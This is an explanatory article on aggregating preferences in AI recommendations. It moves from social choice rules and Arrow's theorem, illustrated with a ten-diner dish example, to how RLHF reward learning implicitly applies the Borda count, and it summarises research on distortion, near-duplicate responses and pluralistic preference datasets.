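# Aggregating Preferences in AI Recommendations: Majorities, Minorities and Individual Constraints

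## Recommending an action to one person and to a group

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into a single choice or ranking. Elections do this with votes. In the 1780s, the French scholars Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet studied ways of counting votes, and work like theirs grew into the field called social choice theory. An AI system faces the same problem when it suggests one film to a household or one restaurant to a party of ten. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives the example of an AI assistant helping a family plan a vacation when its members want different things.

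A system that advises one person has often learned what to recommend from the choices of thousands of strangers, so other people's preferences influence its advice even though only one person has to live with it. How much it matters that most people prefer something depends on whether the system is advising one person or a group.

### Ten people and one dish

Suppose ten people are ordering one dish to share. The kitchen offers a meat dish (A), a nut dish (B) and a plain dish (C), and each person rates all three from 0 to 10.

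| | A: meat dish | B: nut dish | C: plain dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six meat-eaters, each | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Three vegetarians, each | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| One person with a nut allergy | 5 | 0 | 6 |

In economics, a preference is an ordering. A vegetarian at this table prefers B to C and C to A, but the ordering doesn't show how strongly. A rating is a number that a person reports on a given scale. A utility is a number too, but a person's utilities must also determine which gambles they would accept, a definition that *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* (Pennock, Horvitz and Giles, 2000) takes from the theory of choice under risk. If a meat-eater's ratings are utilities, the 8 for B lies halfway between the 10 and the 6, so this person would like getting B for certain exactly as much as a coin toss between A and C. Few people think about coin tosses when they fill in a rating form, so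 a rating is at best a rough report of a utility.

The preference profile is the list of all ten people's preferences over the three dishes. An aggregation rule turns a profile into one choice or one ranking for the group. Some rules need only the orderings, but if a rule needs the numbers, the profile has to include them.

### Personal advice, prediction and group choice

If the person with the allergy is dining alone, an assistant that has their ratings should recommend C, and it has no other preferences to aggregate. The hard part of personal advice is finding out what the person wants. *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that detects someone taking Doritos whenever they are available and infers a preference for them, when the person would rather eat something healthier but gives in to habit.

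Suppose the assistant knows the diner's ratings for A and C but not for B, the nut dish, and predicts the missing rating from other people's ratings. The usual technique for this is collaborative filtering. The other nine people give B an average of 8.3, well above the diner's 5 for A and 6 for C, so the assistant recommends B. A more refined method gives extra weight to people with similar tastes. The diner's ratings for A and C are closer to the vegetarians' (2 and 6) than to the meat-eaters' (10 and 6), and the vegetarians love B. The refined method therefore predicts a rating close to 9, but the diner's true rating is 0.

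In group choice, the ten people eat together and the assistant must recommend one dish for all of them. If it follows the majority, as worked out below, it recommends A. The same diner, with the same tastes, has now received C as personal advice, B as a prediction and A as a group recommendation.

A prediction can be wrong about a fact, in this case what the diner thinks of nuts, and one line about the allergy would correct it. In group choice, the assistant may know all thirty ratings exactly and still face a conflict, because the vegetarians and the meat-eaters want different things. Good advice for one person also may not suit the group. C is right for the allergic diner alone, but nine of the ten people would rather have B.

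A method can also suit one task and fail at another. *Group modeling*, a 2004 study by the computer scientist Judith Masthoff of how a television might choose programmes for several viewers, lists a "most respected person" strategy, also called dictatorship, which follows one member's ratings and uses the others' only to break ties. Masthoff points out that collaborative filtering uses the same procedure under the name "nearest neighbour", predicting what a newcomer will like by copying the person whose taste is closest. That is a sensible way to recommend a film to one person, but if ten people were sharing a meal, it would let one of them choose the food for everyone.

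A system has to justify a recommendation differently to a group than to one person. A shop can tell a single customer that people who bought one item also bought another. Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues (2018) argue in *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* that an explanation to a group has to show how the system took each member's interests into account.

Predicting what a group will choose is a separate task from recommending an option to it. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used data on 282 people who had met in 79 groups to pick a travel destination. A model trained on the groups' actual decisions predicted them better than the standard aggregation rules did. This result doesn't count against using the rules for recommendations, since, as Emamgholizadeh and colleagues note, the rules are meant to find the best option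 for the group under some stated goal. A group may well choose what its most insistent member wants, and an accurate forecast would reproduce that choice.

Ratings that a system collects from people on their own may also be a poor guide to what they want in a group. Mokhtari and Smits (2026), in *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, argue that people adjust their preferences to the company they are in. For example, someone who joins a reading group full of experts may drop their own taste and follow the experts'. This is plausible, but Mokhtari and Smits tested their system only on synthetic data, so their results do not show how common such shifts are.

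### What people want and what they think right

A meat-eater can want the meat dish and still think the group ought to order the plain one, because everybody can eat it. The want is a preference, while the opinion about what the group ought to do is a judgement, which can be correct or mistaken, unlike a liking for meat. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List names votes, preferences, judgements and welfare as separate kinds of input that a collective procedure may combine. Judgements have their own theory, and its central question, according to *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2008), is how a group can reach consistent collective judgements from its members' individual ones.

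Vote counts can mislead when some people report a preference and others a judgement. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises a case that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff constructed in 1994. A population votes between two options, one of which, X, is in the interest of a minority. Only 20% of people believe that X serves the common good. Everyone in the minority votes for their own interest, and everyone else votes for what they believe to be the common good. A fifth of this second group mistakenly believe that X serves it, and X wins with 52%. It follows that the minority makes up 40% of voters, and the remaining 12 points come from a fifth of the other 60%. X therefore gets a majority although 60% of people do not benefit from it and 80% do not believe that it serves the common good.

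Wolff's numbers are contrived, as the summary concedes, but the confusion behind them can easily arise. If a form asks "Which dish is best?", each diner has to decide whether it means best for them or best for the group. The ratings in the table are meant as preferences, but a vegetarian's 2 for the meat dish doesn't show whether they dislike the taste or believe eating meat is wrong.

### Four rules and three answers

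Majority rule compares two dishes at a time and chooses the one that more people prefer. Between A and B, the six meat-eaters prefer A, and so does the allergic diner, who rates A 5 and B 0, so A wins 7 to 3. Between A and C, the vegetarians and the allergic diner prefer C, but A still wins 6 to 4. The rule ignores strength of preference, so a meat-eater who likes A two points better than B has the same influence as a vegetarian who likes B seven points better than A.

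The sum rule adds up the ratings and chooses the option with the largest total, which here is B, with 75 against 71 for A. The six meat-eaters each rate B 2 points lower than A, and the three vegetarians each rate it 7 points higher, a net gain of 9 for B. The allergic diner rates B 5 points lower, which leaves it ahead by 4. The sum rule gives those 5 points, the difference between a dull dinner and an allergic reaction, the same weight as a mild disappointment of 1 point for each of five people.

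The least-misery rule chooses the dish with the highest minimum rating, which is C with a 6. The product rule multiplies the ratings instead of adding them, so very low ratings sharply reduce a dish's score and a single 0 rules it out. C wins again, with about 60 million against 40 million for A.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule (pairwise contests won) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
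| Sum rule (total of ratings) | 71 | 75 | 60 | B |
| Least-misery rule (lowest rating) | 2 | 0 | 6 | C |
| Product rule (product, in millions) | 40 | 0 | 60 | C |

The preferences are the same in every row, so the choice of rule determines what the group eats. *Aggregation* rightly calls that choice a value judgement. Each rule also has a drawback that its users should be ready to justify. Under the least-misery rule, six people give up 4 points each, and the group passes over a dish that nine of them prefer.

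### The rules in group recommender systems

Group recommender systems, which pick items for several people at once, use these rules. Masthoff set out ten strategies for building such systems, about half of them from social choice theory. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) report in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* that such strategies are still widely used, either as the actual procedure or as the baseline for newer ones. When they asked small language models to apply the rules, the models became less accurate once a group had more than about 100 ratings.

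Early systems used different rules. PolyLens recommended films to groups of friends by least misery, on the assumption that a small group is only as happy as its unhappiest member. Intrigue suggested sights to groups of tourists by a weighted sum, with extra weight for children and disabled people. Weights can have odd effects. If the allergic diner's ratings counted double, the sum rule would choose A instead of B, by 76 to 75. C would win only if the weight exceeded twelve.

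MusicFX, which chose the background music in a company fitness centre, used a version of what Masthoff calls "average without misery". This method removes every item that anyone rates below a threshold, then picks the remaining item with the highest average rating. The threshold is a simple form of welfare floor. MusicFX instead drew at random from the top stations, so that the same one would not always play. At the shared table, B wins if there is no threshold. A threshold of 1 removes B, so A wins, and a threshold of 3 also removes A, which leaves C.

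Masthoff saw drawbacks in both of the most common rules. Under the sum rule, a viewer with minority tastes may lose out every time, and this risk grows with the size of the group. Under the least misery rule, one person's dislike is enough to keep everyone else from something they all badly want to see. She objected more strongly to the principle, accepted by many voting theorists, that an option that beats every other by majority should come first. Suppose three viewers rate one clip 10, 1 and 10, and every other clip 9, 9 and 9. The first clip wins each majority contest by two to one, but showing it makes one viewer miserable to give the other two one extra point each.

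To see whether ordinary people shared her doubts, Masthoff gave 39 computing students three imaginary viewers' ratings of a set of clips, including one rated 10, 1 and 10, and asked which clips the three should watch together. Seven students produced exactly the sequence that averaging would give, five followed least misery throughout, and five followed average without misery. Nobody chose each clip by counting the viewers' votes for their favourites, and nobody used a rule based on pairwise majorities. Ten students at some point placed a clip ahead of one that every viewer liked at least as much and at least one liked more. Eight of them put a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 ahead of one rated 6, 9 and 7, and two of the eight said they were considering how unequal the ratings were.

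This is decent evidence that people who choose for others try to spare everyone a bad time, but weaker evidence about which rule is right. The students were choosing television clips for imaginary people and gave up nothing themselves. Several sequences also fit more than one rule, so a match is not enough to tell what a student had in mind.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

At the shared table majority rule at least gives a clear ranking: A beats B, B beats C by 9 to 1, and A beats C. It does not always do so. Let three colleagues choose between soup, pasta and curry, with these preferences:

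- The first prefers soup to pasta and pasta to curry.
- The second prefers pasta to curry and curry to soup.
- The third prefers curry to soup and soup to pasta.

Suppose an assistant is recommending one dish to a group of three people. Two of them prefer soup to pasta and two prefer pasta to curry, yet two also prefer curry to soup. Whatever the assistant recommends, two of the three would rather have something else. This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet described in 1785. If the group votes on two dishes and then on the winner against the third, the order decides the outcome. Curry wins if the first vote is between soup and pasta, and soup wins if it is between pasta and curry.

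Perhaps some cleverer way of combining rankings would avoid the trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that none does, given certain requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions in their now standard form:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
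- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning no single person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Opinions about a third option make no difference.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule fails the second, and the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a person's ranking, fails the last.

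The theorem shows that any rule of this kind will break one of the conditions for some possible preferences, not that every group is stuck. If preferences have a helpful structure, the problem may never arise. For example, suppose the dishes differ only in how spicy they are, and everyone likes a dish less the further it is from their favourite level of spiciness. Then majority voting among an odd number of people will not produce a cycle. Some political theorists have concluded from Arrow's result that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that the five conditions demand too much, and the last, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, has drawn much criticism.

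### What comparable ratings add

Arrow's rules use only people's rankings. He deliberately left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The sum rule does this with ratings, and the least-misery and product rules do something similar. Whether these rules can avoid his theorem's impossibility result depends on whether a rating of 6 from one diner means the same as a 6 from another.

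The same rating may not mean the same thing from different people. Masthoff gives the example of Pete, who is negative about everything, and Tim, who likes everything, so Pete's 7 may be higher praise than Tim's 9. Pennock and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to rescale each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. At the shared table, a meat-eater's ratings for A, B and C become 1, 0.5 and 0, a vegetarian's become 0, 1 and 0.57, and the allergic diner's become 0.83, 0 and 1. This doesn't change anyone's ranking or the gambles they would accept. But the totals are now 6.83 for A, 6 for B and 2.71 for C, so the sum rule selects the meat dish (A) instead of the nut dish (B). Least misery now ties all three dishes, because each has a 0 from someone, and a meat-eater's lukewarm opinion of the plain dish (C) counts the same as an allergy.

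Having separate ratings from each person is therefore not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen proved that an impossibility like Arrow's remains even when a rule uses everyone's utilities, if those utilities cannot be compared between people. Comparing them makes it possible to avoid this result, but the rules require different degrees of comparability. The sum rule requires a one-point difference to mean the same for everyone, while least misery requires a rating of 2 to be equally bad for everyone. The product rule also needs a true zero. It protected the allergic diner from the nuts only because the kitchen's scale happened to start at 0. If the scale had run from 1 to 11 and everyone had added one point to each rating, the sum and least-misery rules would make the same choices as before, but the product rule would switch to B, with a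 product of about 531 million against 287 million for A and 282 million for C.

The same problem arises in predicting a user's ratings. Pennock and colleagues adapted Arrow's conditions to collaborative filtering and added that the result should not depend on how each user uses the rating scale. When a user has more than two items still to rate, the only method that meets these conditions is to pick one other user and copy that person's preferences. If differences between ratings are comparable across users, weighted averages also become possible, and many systems used them in practice. Neither method would have helped the allergic diner, whose closest match at the table was a vegetarian who rated the nut dish 9.

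A more modest way out is to have people grade the options in words they all understand alike, such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", and to rank each option by its middle grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, at least with an odd number of people. It requires a shared vocabulary but no adding up of utilities. If the diners' ratings serve as grades, the medians are 10 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C, so the group eats meat. The median for A would still be 10 even if the vegetarians and the allergic diner all lowered their grades for it to 0.

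## The voting rule hidden in training on pooled preferences

The rules described so far start from a full preference profile, but developers of language models usually have much less information. They ask many people to compare pairs of responses, pool the answers without recording who gave them, and fit a single scoring system to the pool. The fitting applies an aggregation rule even though nobody has to choose one. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), that rule is most often the Borda count, even where designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

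### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. From many such labels, developers train a reward model, which gives each response x a number r(x), its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula converts two rewards into the share of labels that each response should win:

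P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards predict an even split. A reward gap of 1 in x's favor predicts that x wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the actual labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the loss, a total to which each label adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A label adds about 0.05 if the reward model gave the winner a 95% chance, and about 3 if it gave the winner a 5% chance.

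The formula has a reward for each response but no term for the person who is choosing. If seven people prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, the formula treats them exactly like ten answers from one wavering person who leans towards A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training of this kind treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. That does little harm if a question has a right answer and people sometimes slip, but the three vegetarians at the shared table meant to rate the meat dish 2.

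*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is one example, and the labeller's instructions can be another. For instance, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and the input to a reward model trained on the mixture does not indicate which standard a label reflects.

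In the second stage, developers train the language model itself to produce responses with high rewards, subject to a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

maximise: average reward − λ × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the responses have shifted, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for shifting them. At the optimum, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. When λ is small, even a slight difference in reward greatly affects what the model produces.

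### Why rewards follow Borda scores

Suppose the ten diners provide the labels and every pair of dishes comes up equally often. A then beats B in 70% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 90%. No three rewards fit all of these figures, because with rewards that match the 70% and the 90%, the formula predicts that A beats C about 95% of the time. The best fit gives A a reward of 1.17, B 1.03 and C 0.

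| Comparison | Actual share of labels | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 54% |
| A beats C | 60% | 76% |
| B beats C | 90% | 74% |

The predictions are 16 points off for every pair, but they match each dish's average win rate in the data, which is 65% for A, 60% for B and 25% for C. A dish's average win rate is its Borda score. The match in averages is the key to the theorem that an unrestricted reward model, which can give each response any number, ranks responses by their Borda scores.

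1. Raise r(x) slightly. For comparisons of x with y, the loss then changes at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x beats y), which is the predicted win rate minus the actual one.
2. At the best fit no small change reduces the loss, so these differences must average zero over all opponents y. The Borda score of x therefore equals the average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over y.
3. If a response's comparison with itself counts as an even split, this average is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward.

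Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the theorem for RLHF with hidden context.

The classic Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. At the shared table A gets 13 points, B 12 and C 5, so the hidden rule picks A, as majority rule does, but by only one point. The second stage of training can greatly widen that lead. If the starting model suggests each dish equally often and λ is 1, the trained model suggests A 46% of the time and B 40%. If λ is 0.1, it suggests A 81% of the time, B 19%, and C almost never.

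Borda scores favour responses that many people find acceptable over those that fewer people strongly prefer. This can produce sensible compromises, but critics of the rule say it also favours bland responses. The score measures how often people prefer a response, not how much depends on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families, so responses that mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, lose most comparisons. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they need to pay for college.

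Real reward models are restricted because one set of parameters has to score every response to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, training can rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse. This can happen when getting the unanimous comparison wrong lets the model match a larger number of other comparisons. The proof doesn't estimate how often this happens, but it means that actual training may lack even the good properties of the Borda count.

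### Near-copies and false answers

Suppose the kitchen adds a fourth dish, C′, which is the plain dish with a little less salt. Everyone ranks it just below C. With four dishes, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1.

| Borda points | A: meat | B: nut | C: plain | C′: near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six meat-eaters | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Three vegetarians | 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Person with the allergy | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
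| Total | 19 | 21 | 15 | 5 |

Now B wins by 21 to 19. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and A still beats every other dish by majority. The extra dish helps B because nine people prefer B to it and only six prefer A to it.

Language models often produce near-copies because they can word the same answer in many ways. How many of these wordings end up in the training data depends on how developers sampled them and has little to do with what people want. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that under standard reward learning, adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards of others. Their remedy gives each response a weight based on how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies split a weight between them. If C and C′ split the weight of one dish, A leads again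 by 13 to 12. In a test on a single prompt, with language models standing in for human annotators, added copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones.

The remedy assumes that people value similar responses about equally, so it depends on a good measure of similarity. "Contains nuts" and "contains no nuts" differ by only one word, but a diner who can't eat nuts would value them very differently.

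The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose two meat-eaters in the four-dish contest falsely report that they like B least. B drops from 21 points to 17, and A wins with 19.

### Replacing split labels by the majority label

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's answer. At the shared table, the 70% of labels for A over B would become 100%, and so would the other two majorities. A dish's average win rate is then the share of its opponents that it beats by majority, and training ranks the dishes by Copeland's rule, which counts majority contests won. That puts A first, as before. (When labels are unanimous, a wider gap in rewards always lowers the loss, so the rewards would grow without limit unless training also penalised large ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the theorem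 still holds with such a penalty.)

Under Copeland's rule, A stays first here despite the near-copy because it beats all three other dishes. In other cases, a near-copy can change the result. In the earlier cycle between soup, pasta and curry, each dish wins one contest. If a near-copy of pasta is added and all three colleagues rank it just below the original, soup and pasta have two wins each while curry still has one.

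Using majority labels discards information. After the replacement, the data from the ten diners are identical to data from ten people who all rank A first, B second and C third, so they no longer show that four of the diners would rather eat C than A.

### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Suppose a hundred people each compare x with y once, and the labels split evenly. They may have no preference and have picked at random, or half may strongly prefer x and half strongly prefer y. The pooled data are the same in both cases, but in the second, either choice badly disappoints fifty people.

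Pooled labels can fail to reveal even the average reward. Suppose one person's reward for x is 10 higher than for y, while another person's is 5 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first almost always chooses x and the second almost always chooses y, so x wins 50.3% of their labels. Two people who both prefer x by a gap of 0.013 would produce the same percentage, although the average gap is 2.5 in the first case and only 0.013 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with just two people and two responses, no training method can recover the average rewards of every possible population, even from unlimited data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

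*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a second comparison from each person would add. It assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that developers can ask about any mix of features. It also scales everyone's weights to the same overall length, which settles by assumption how to compare one person's utility with another's. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to show how unequally people fare under that response.

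Suppose two populations differ only in their tastes for heat and sweetness. In the first, half the people like both and half dislike both. In the second, the four combinations of liking and disliking are equally common. A question about either taste alone would split both populations evenly. But a dish that is hot and sweet would delight half of the first population and repel the other half, while in the second it would delight a quarter, repel a quarter and leave the rest indifferent. Asking each person about both tastes would distinguish the populations, because in the first, a person's answer about heat predicts their answer about sweetness.

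Ge and colleagues proved that, in their model, two comparisons per person reveal the entire distribution of tastes. One is enough if people answer only when their preference is strong. Developers could then apply rules that take inequality into account. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two tie under the sum rule, but the first wins under the product rule. But the second comparison helps only if developers record that both answers came from the same person, and pooled preference data lack that link.

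### Distortion: how much average welfare a rule can lose

If the ratings at the shared table are utilities, the ratio of the best total to the total under a rule that chooses A instead of B is 75/71, or about 1.06. A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates the distortion of the main training methods.

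They assumed that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. When β is high, people make fewer mistakes, but their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one response, because they choose almost as consistently when they care a little as when they care a lot.

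If each person provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The Borda count, and hence RLHF without the penalty for leaving the starting model, never exceeds the square of this number. For large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the optimum.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best guarantee any rule can give | Guarantee proved for Borda |
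|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof that no rule can do better uses a population in which a small minority has a strong preference. Let β be 5, and let 9.2% of people get utility 1 from a special response and nothing from any other. The remaining people get 0.04 from every response except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, and the others choose against it 55% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other responses are also even. The special response therefore can't be identified from the data, although its average utility is 0.092 and that of every other response is 0.036. If there are many responses, no rule can do better than picking one at random, which will almost certainly miss the special one.

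Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do far worse once the penalty for moving away from the starting model applies. In their example, most people get utility 1 from a response R, 1/β from P and nothing from Q, while a tiny minority likes only Q. Nearly all the comparisons involve R, but the starting model hardly ever produces R and the penalty keeps it that way, so the choice is effectively between P and Q. Both almost always lose to R. When β is 5 and comparisons between P and Q are rare enough, a minority of 2.3% is enough to make Q lose slightly less often than P. Training then favours Q, although P has more than eight times its average utility. When β is 10, a minority of 0.016% is enough, and P has more than 600 times Q's average utility. If developers choose the pairs in certain correlated ways, the distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. Direct preference optimisation,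 a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

In this example, a tiny minority gets the outcome it prefers and everyone else is worse off. Distortion measures the loss in average welfare, so high distortion may reflect harm to a majority, and low distortion does not show that a rule treats minorities well.

A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, proves that the exponential losses come from a mismatch between the responses that people compared and those that the starting model produces. The proof is for a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. A tenfold mismatch makes B only 2.3. Without a mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant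 factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of responses that their own model is likely to give, but this doesn't remove the loss that comes from having one comparison per person.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another method skips the rewards and uses the comparisons to choose a lottery over responses. Two lotteries can be compared by drawing a response from each and asking which response people prefer. Averaged over people and draws, a maximal lottery wins at least as often as it loses against any other lottery. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. At the shared table it picks A, with or without the near-copy of C. In the cycle between soup, pasta and curry, it picks each with probability one third and never picks the near-copy of pasta. Exact duplicates never affect the outcome of a maximal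 lottery, but near-copies sometimes can, according to Halpern and colleagues.

Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. It trains the model against versions of itself to find a policy, or probability distribution over responses, that no permitted rival beats on average. In game theory, this is called a Nash equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues proved that the policy's distortion never exceeds the best possible guarantee in the table above, regardless of how the developers chose the comparisons or how close they keep the model to its starting point.

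The proof places a straight-line limit on the curve σ. For any two utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β is its average slope from 0 to β. Draw x from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. Since no rival beats the Nash policy, the left side averages at least zero, so L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best average. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula for the best guarantee. The ratio also has a plain meaning: it is how much more a faint preference counts, per unit of utility, than one at full strength. When β is 5, it counts about 2.5 times as much.

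This is the best guarantee for average welfare that such data allow, but when β is 10, Nash learning may still deliver only a fifth of the achievable average. It also does not protect a minority that loses every contest, so at the shared table it would recommend meat every time.

The guarantee can also hold for separate groups if the system knows which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that achieves the same bound for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the best single lottery achieved on average 1.08 times the welfare of their method and 1.28 times that of ordinary Nash learning. When nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the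 group's distortion can approach 1. If group membership is unrelated to taste, the worst case does not improve.

### The same welfare as a random labeller

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under several assumptions, training on pooled preferences has exactly the same expected effect on each person's welfare as picking one labeller at random for each question and giving the response that person chooses.

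Suppose a model trained on the ten diners' pooled preferences chooses between two dishes at a time, each pair comes up equally often, and the model picks each dish with the probability its rewards predict. It picks A over B 54% of the time, whereas a random diner would do so 70% of the time. Over all three pairs, however, the model serves each dish as often as random diners would, because training matches each dish's average win rate to its average in the diners' choices. On average, a meat-eater gets a dish they rate 8.5, a vegetarian one they rate 5.5 and the allergic diner one they rate 3.2. Tossing a coin for each pair would give them 8, 5.7 and 3.7, so pooled training leaves the vegetarians and the allergic diner, four of the ten, worse off than chance would.

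The equivalence requires that people's utilities be weighted sums of the same fixed features that the reward model uses. Questions must also come up as often in use as they did in training, and training must have reached a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the loss. The model must also choose between responses with the probabilities that its rewards predict. If developers push it to always give the highest-reward response, it gives the Borda winner instead, and the equivalence fails.

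If labellers answer completely consistently and each is equally likely to label any question, pooled training has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship, a rule designers can also adopt on purpose. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a false answer matters only when the system draws the person who gave it. In the earlier example, two meat-eaters gained by lying about B because the dish with the most points won outright, so a few points could change the result. When the model chooses by probability, the same lie moves servings from B to the plain dishes, which the two meat-eaters like even less.

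A random dictatorship can nevertheless fall short of the best average welfare by an arbitrarily large factor. This happens when a few people feel very strongly and nearly everyone else has a faint preference the other way. The limits found by Gölz and colleagues do not apply here, because they assume that everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for such losses in data on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In each, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare, because the extreme pattern did not occur.

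## How unusual preferences get lost

If a trained model shows no trace of an unusual preference, the labels may never have recorded it. The developers may not have asked anyone who held it, or may not have offered a response that would have revealed it. In that case they need new data, because no aggregation rule can recover a preference that is missing from the labels. It is also possible that the labels did record the preference but other people's preferences outweighed it. Developers who kept the original labels can then combine them differently.

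### The people asked and the answers offered

Only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). If one person in 200 holds some preference, there is a 56% chance that a random sample of 115 people will include nobody who holds it. Each prompt also went to a single annotator, so we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have disagreed.

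A dataset can miss unusual preferences if the candidate responses are all alike, even if the right people choose between them. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the candidate replies are all secular, a religious annotator can only pick the least unsatisfactory one, and the dataset will record that choice as a preference.

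To see how common this problem is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests and chose one of four responses to each. For most requests, two responses reflected opposite values and a third was balanced. The values came from two dimensions that explain much of the variation in worldwide values surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression").

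In all five countries, people's choices spread widely over both dimensions, with most people near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, the models' responses fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of the human scores reached the models' minimum on both dimensions. A set of four responses from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. GPT-4o classified the responses, and it was 80 to 91% accurate on responses whose values the researchers already knew. Newer models may behave differently.

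The two figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers simply asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". They also tested whether training could teach a model each of the four values, using GPT-4o as an annotator that always chose according to that value. The trained models beat the originals only slightly more often than chance when the candidate responses were ordinary ones, even from 21 different models, but they won about 70 to 90% of the time with the more varied candidates. Zhang and colleagues used this prompting method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. It records who made each comparison, and at least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

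### Merging the labels

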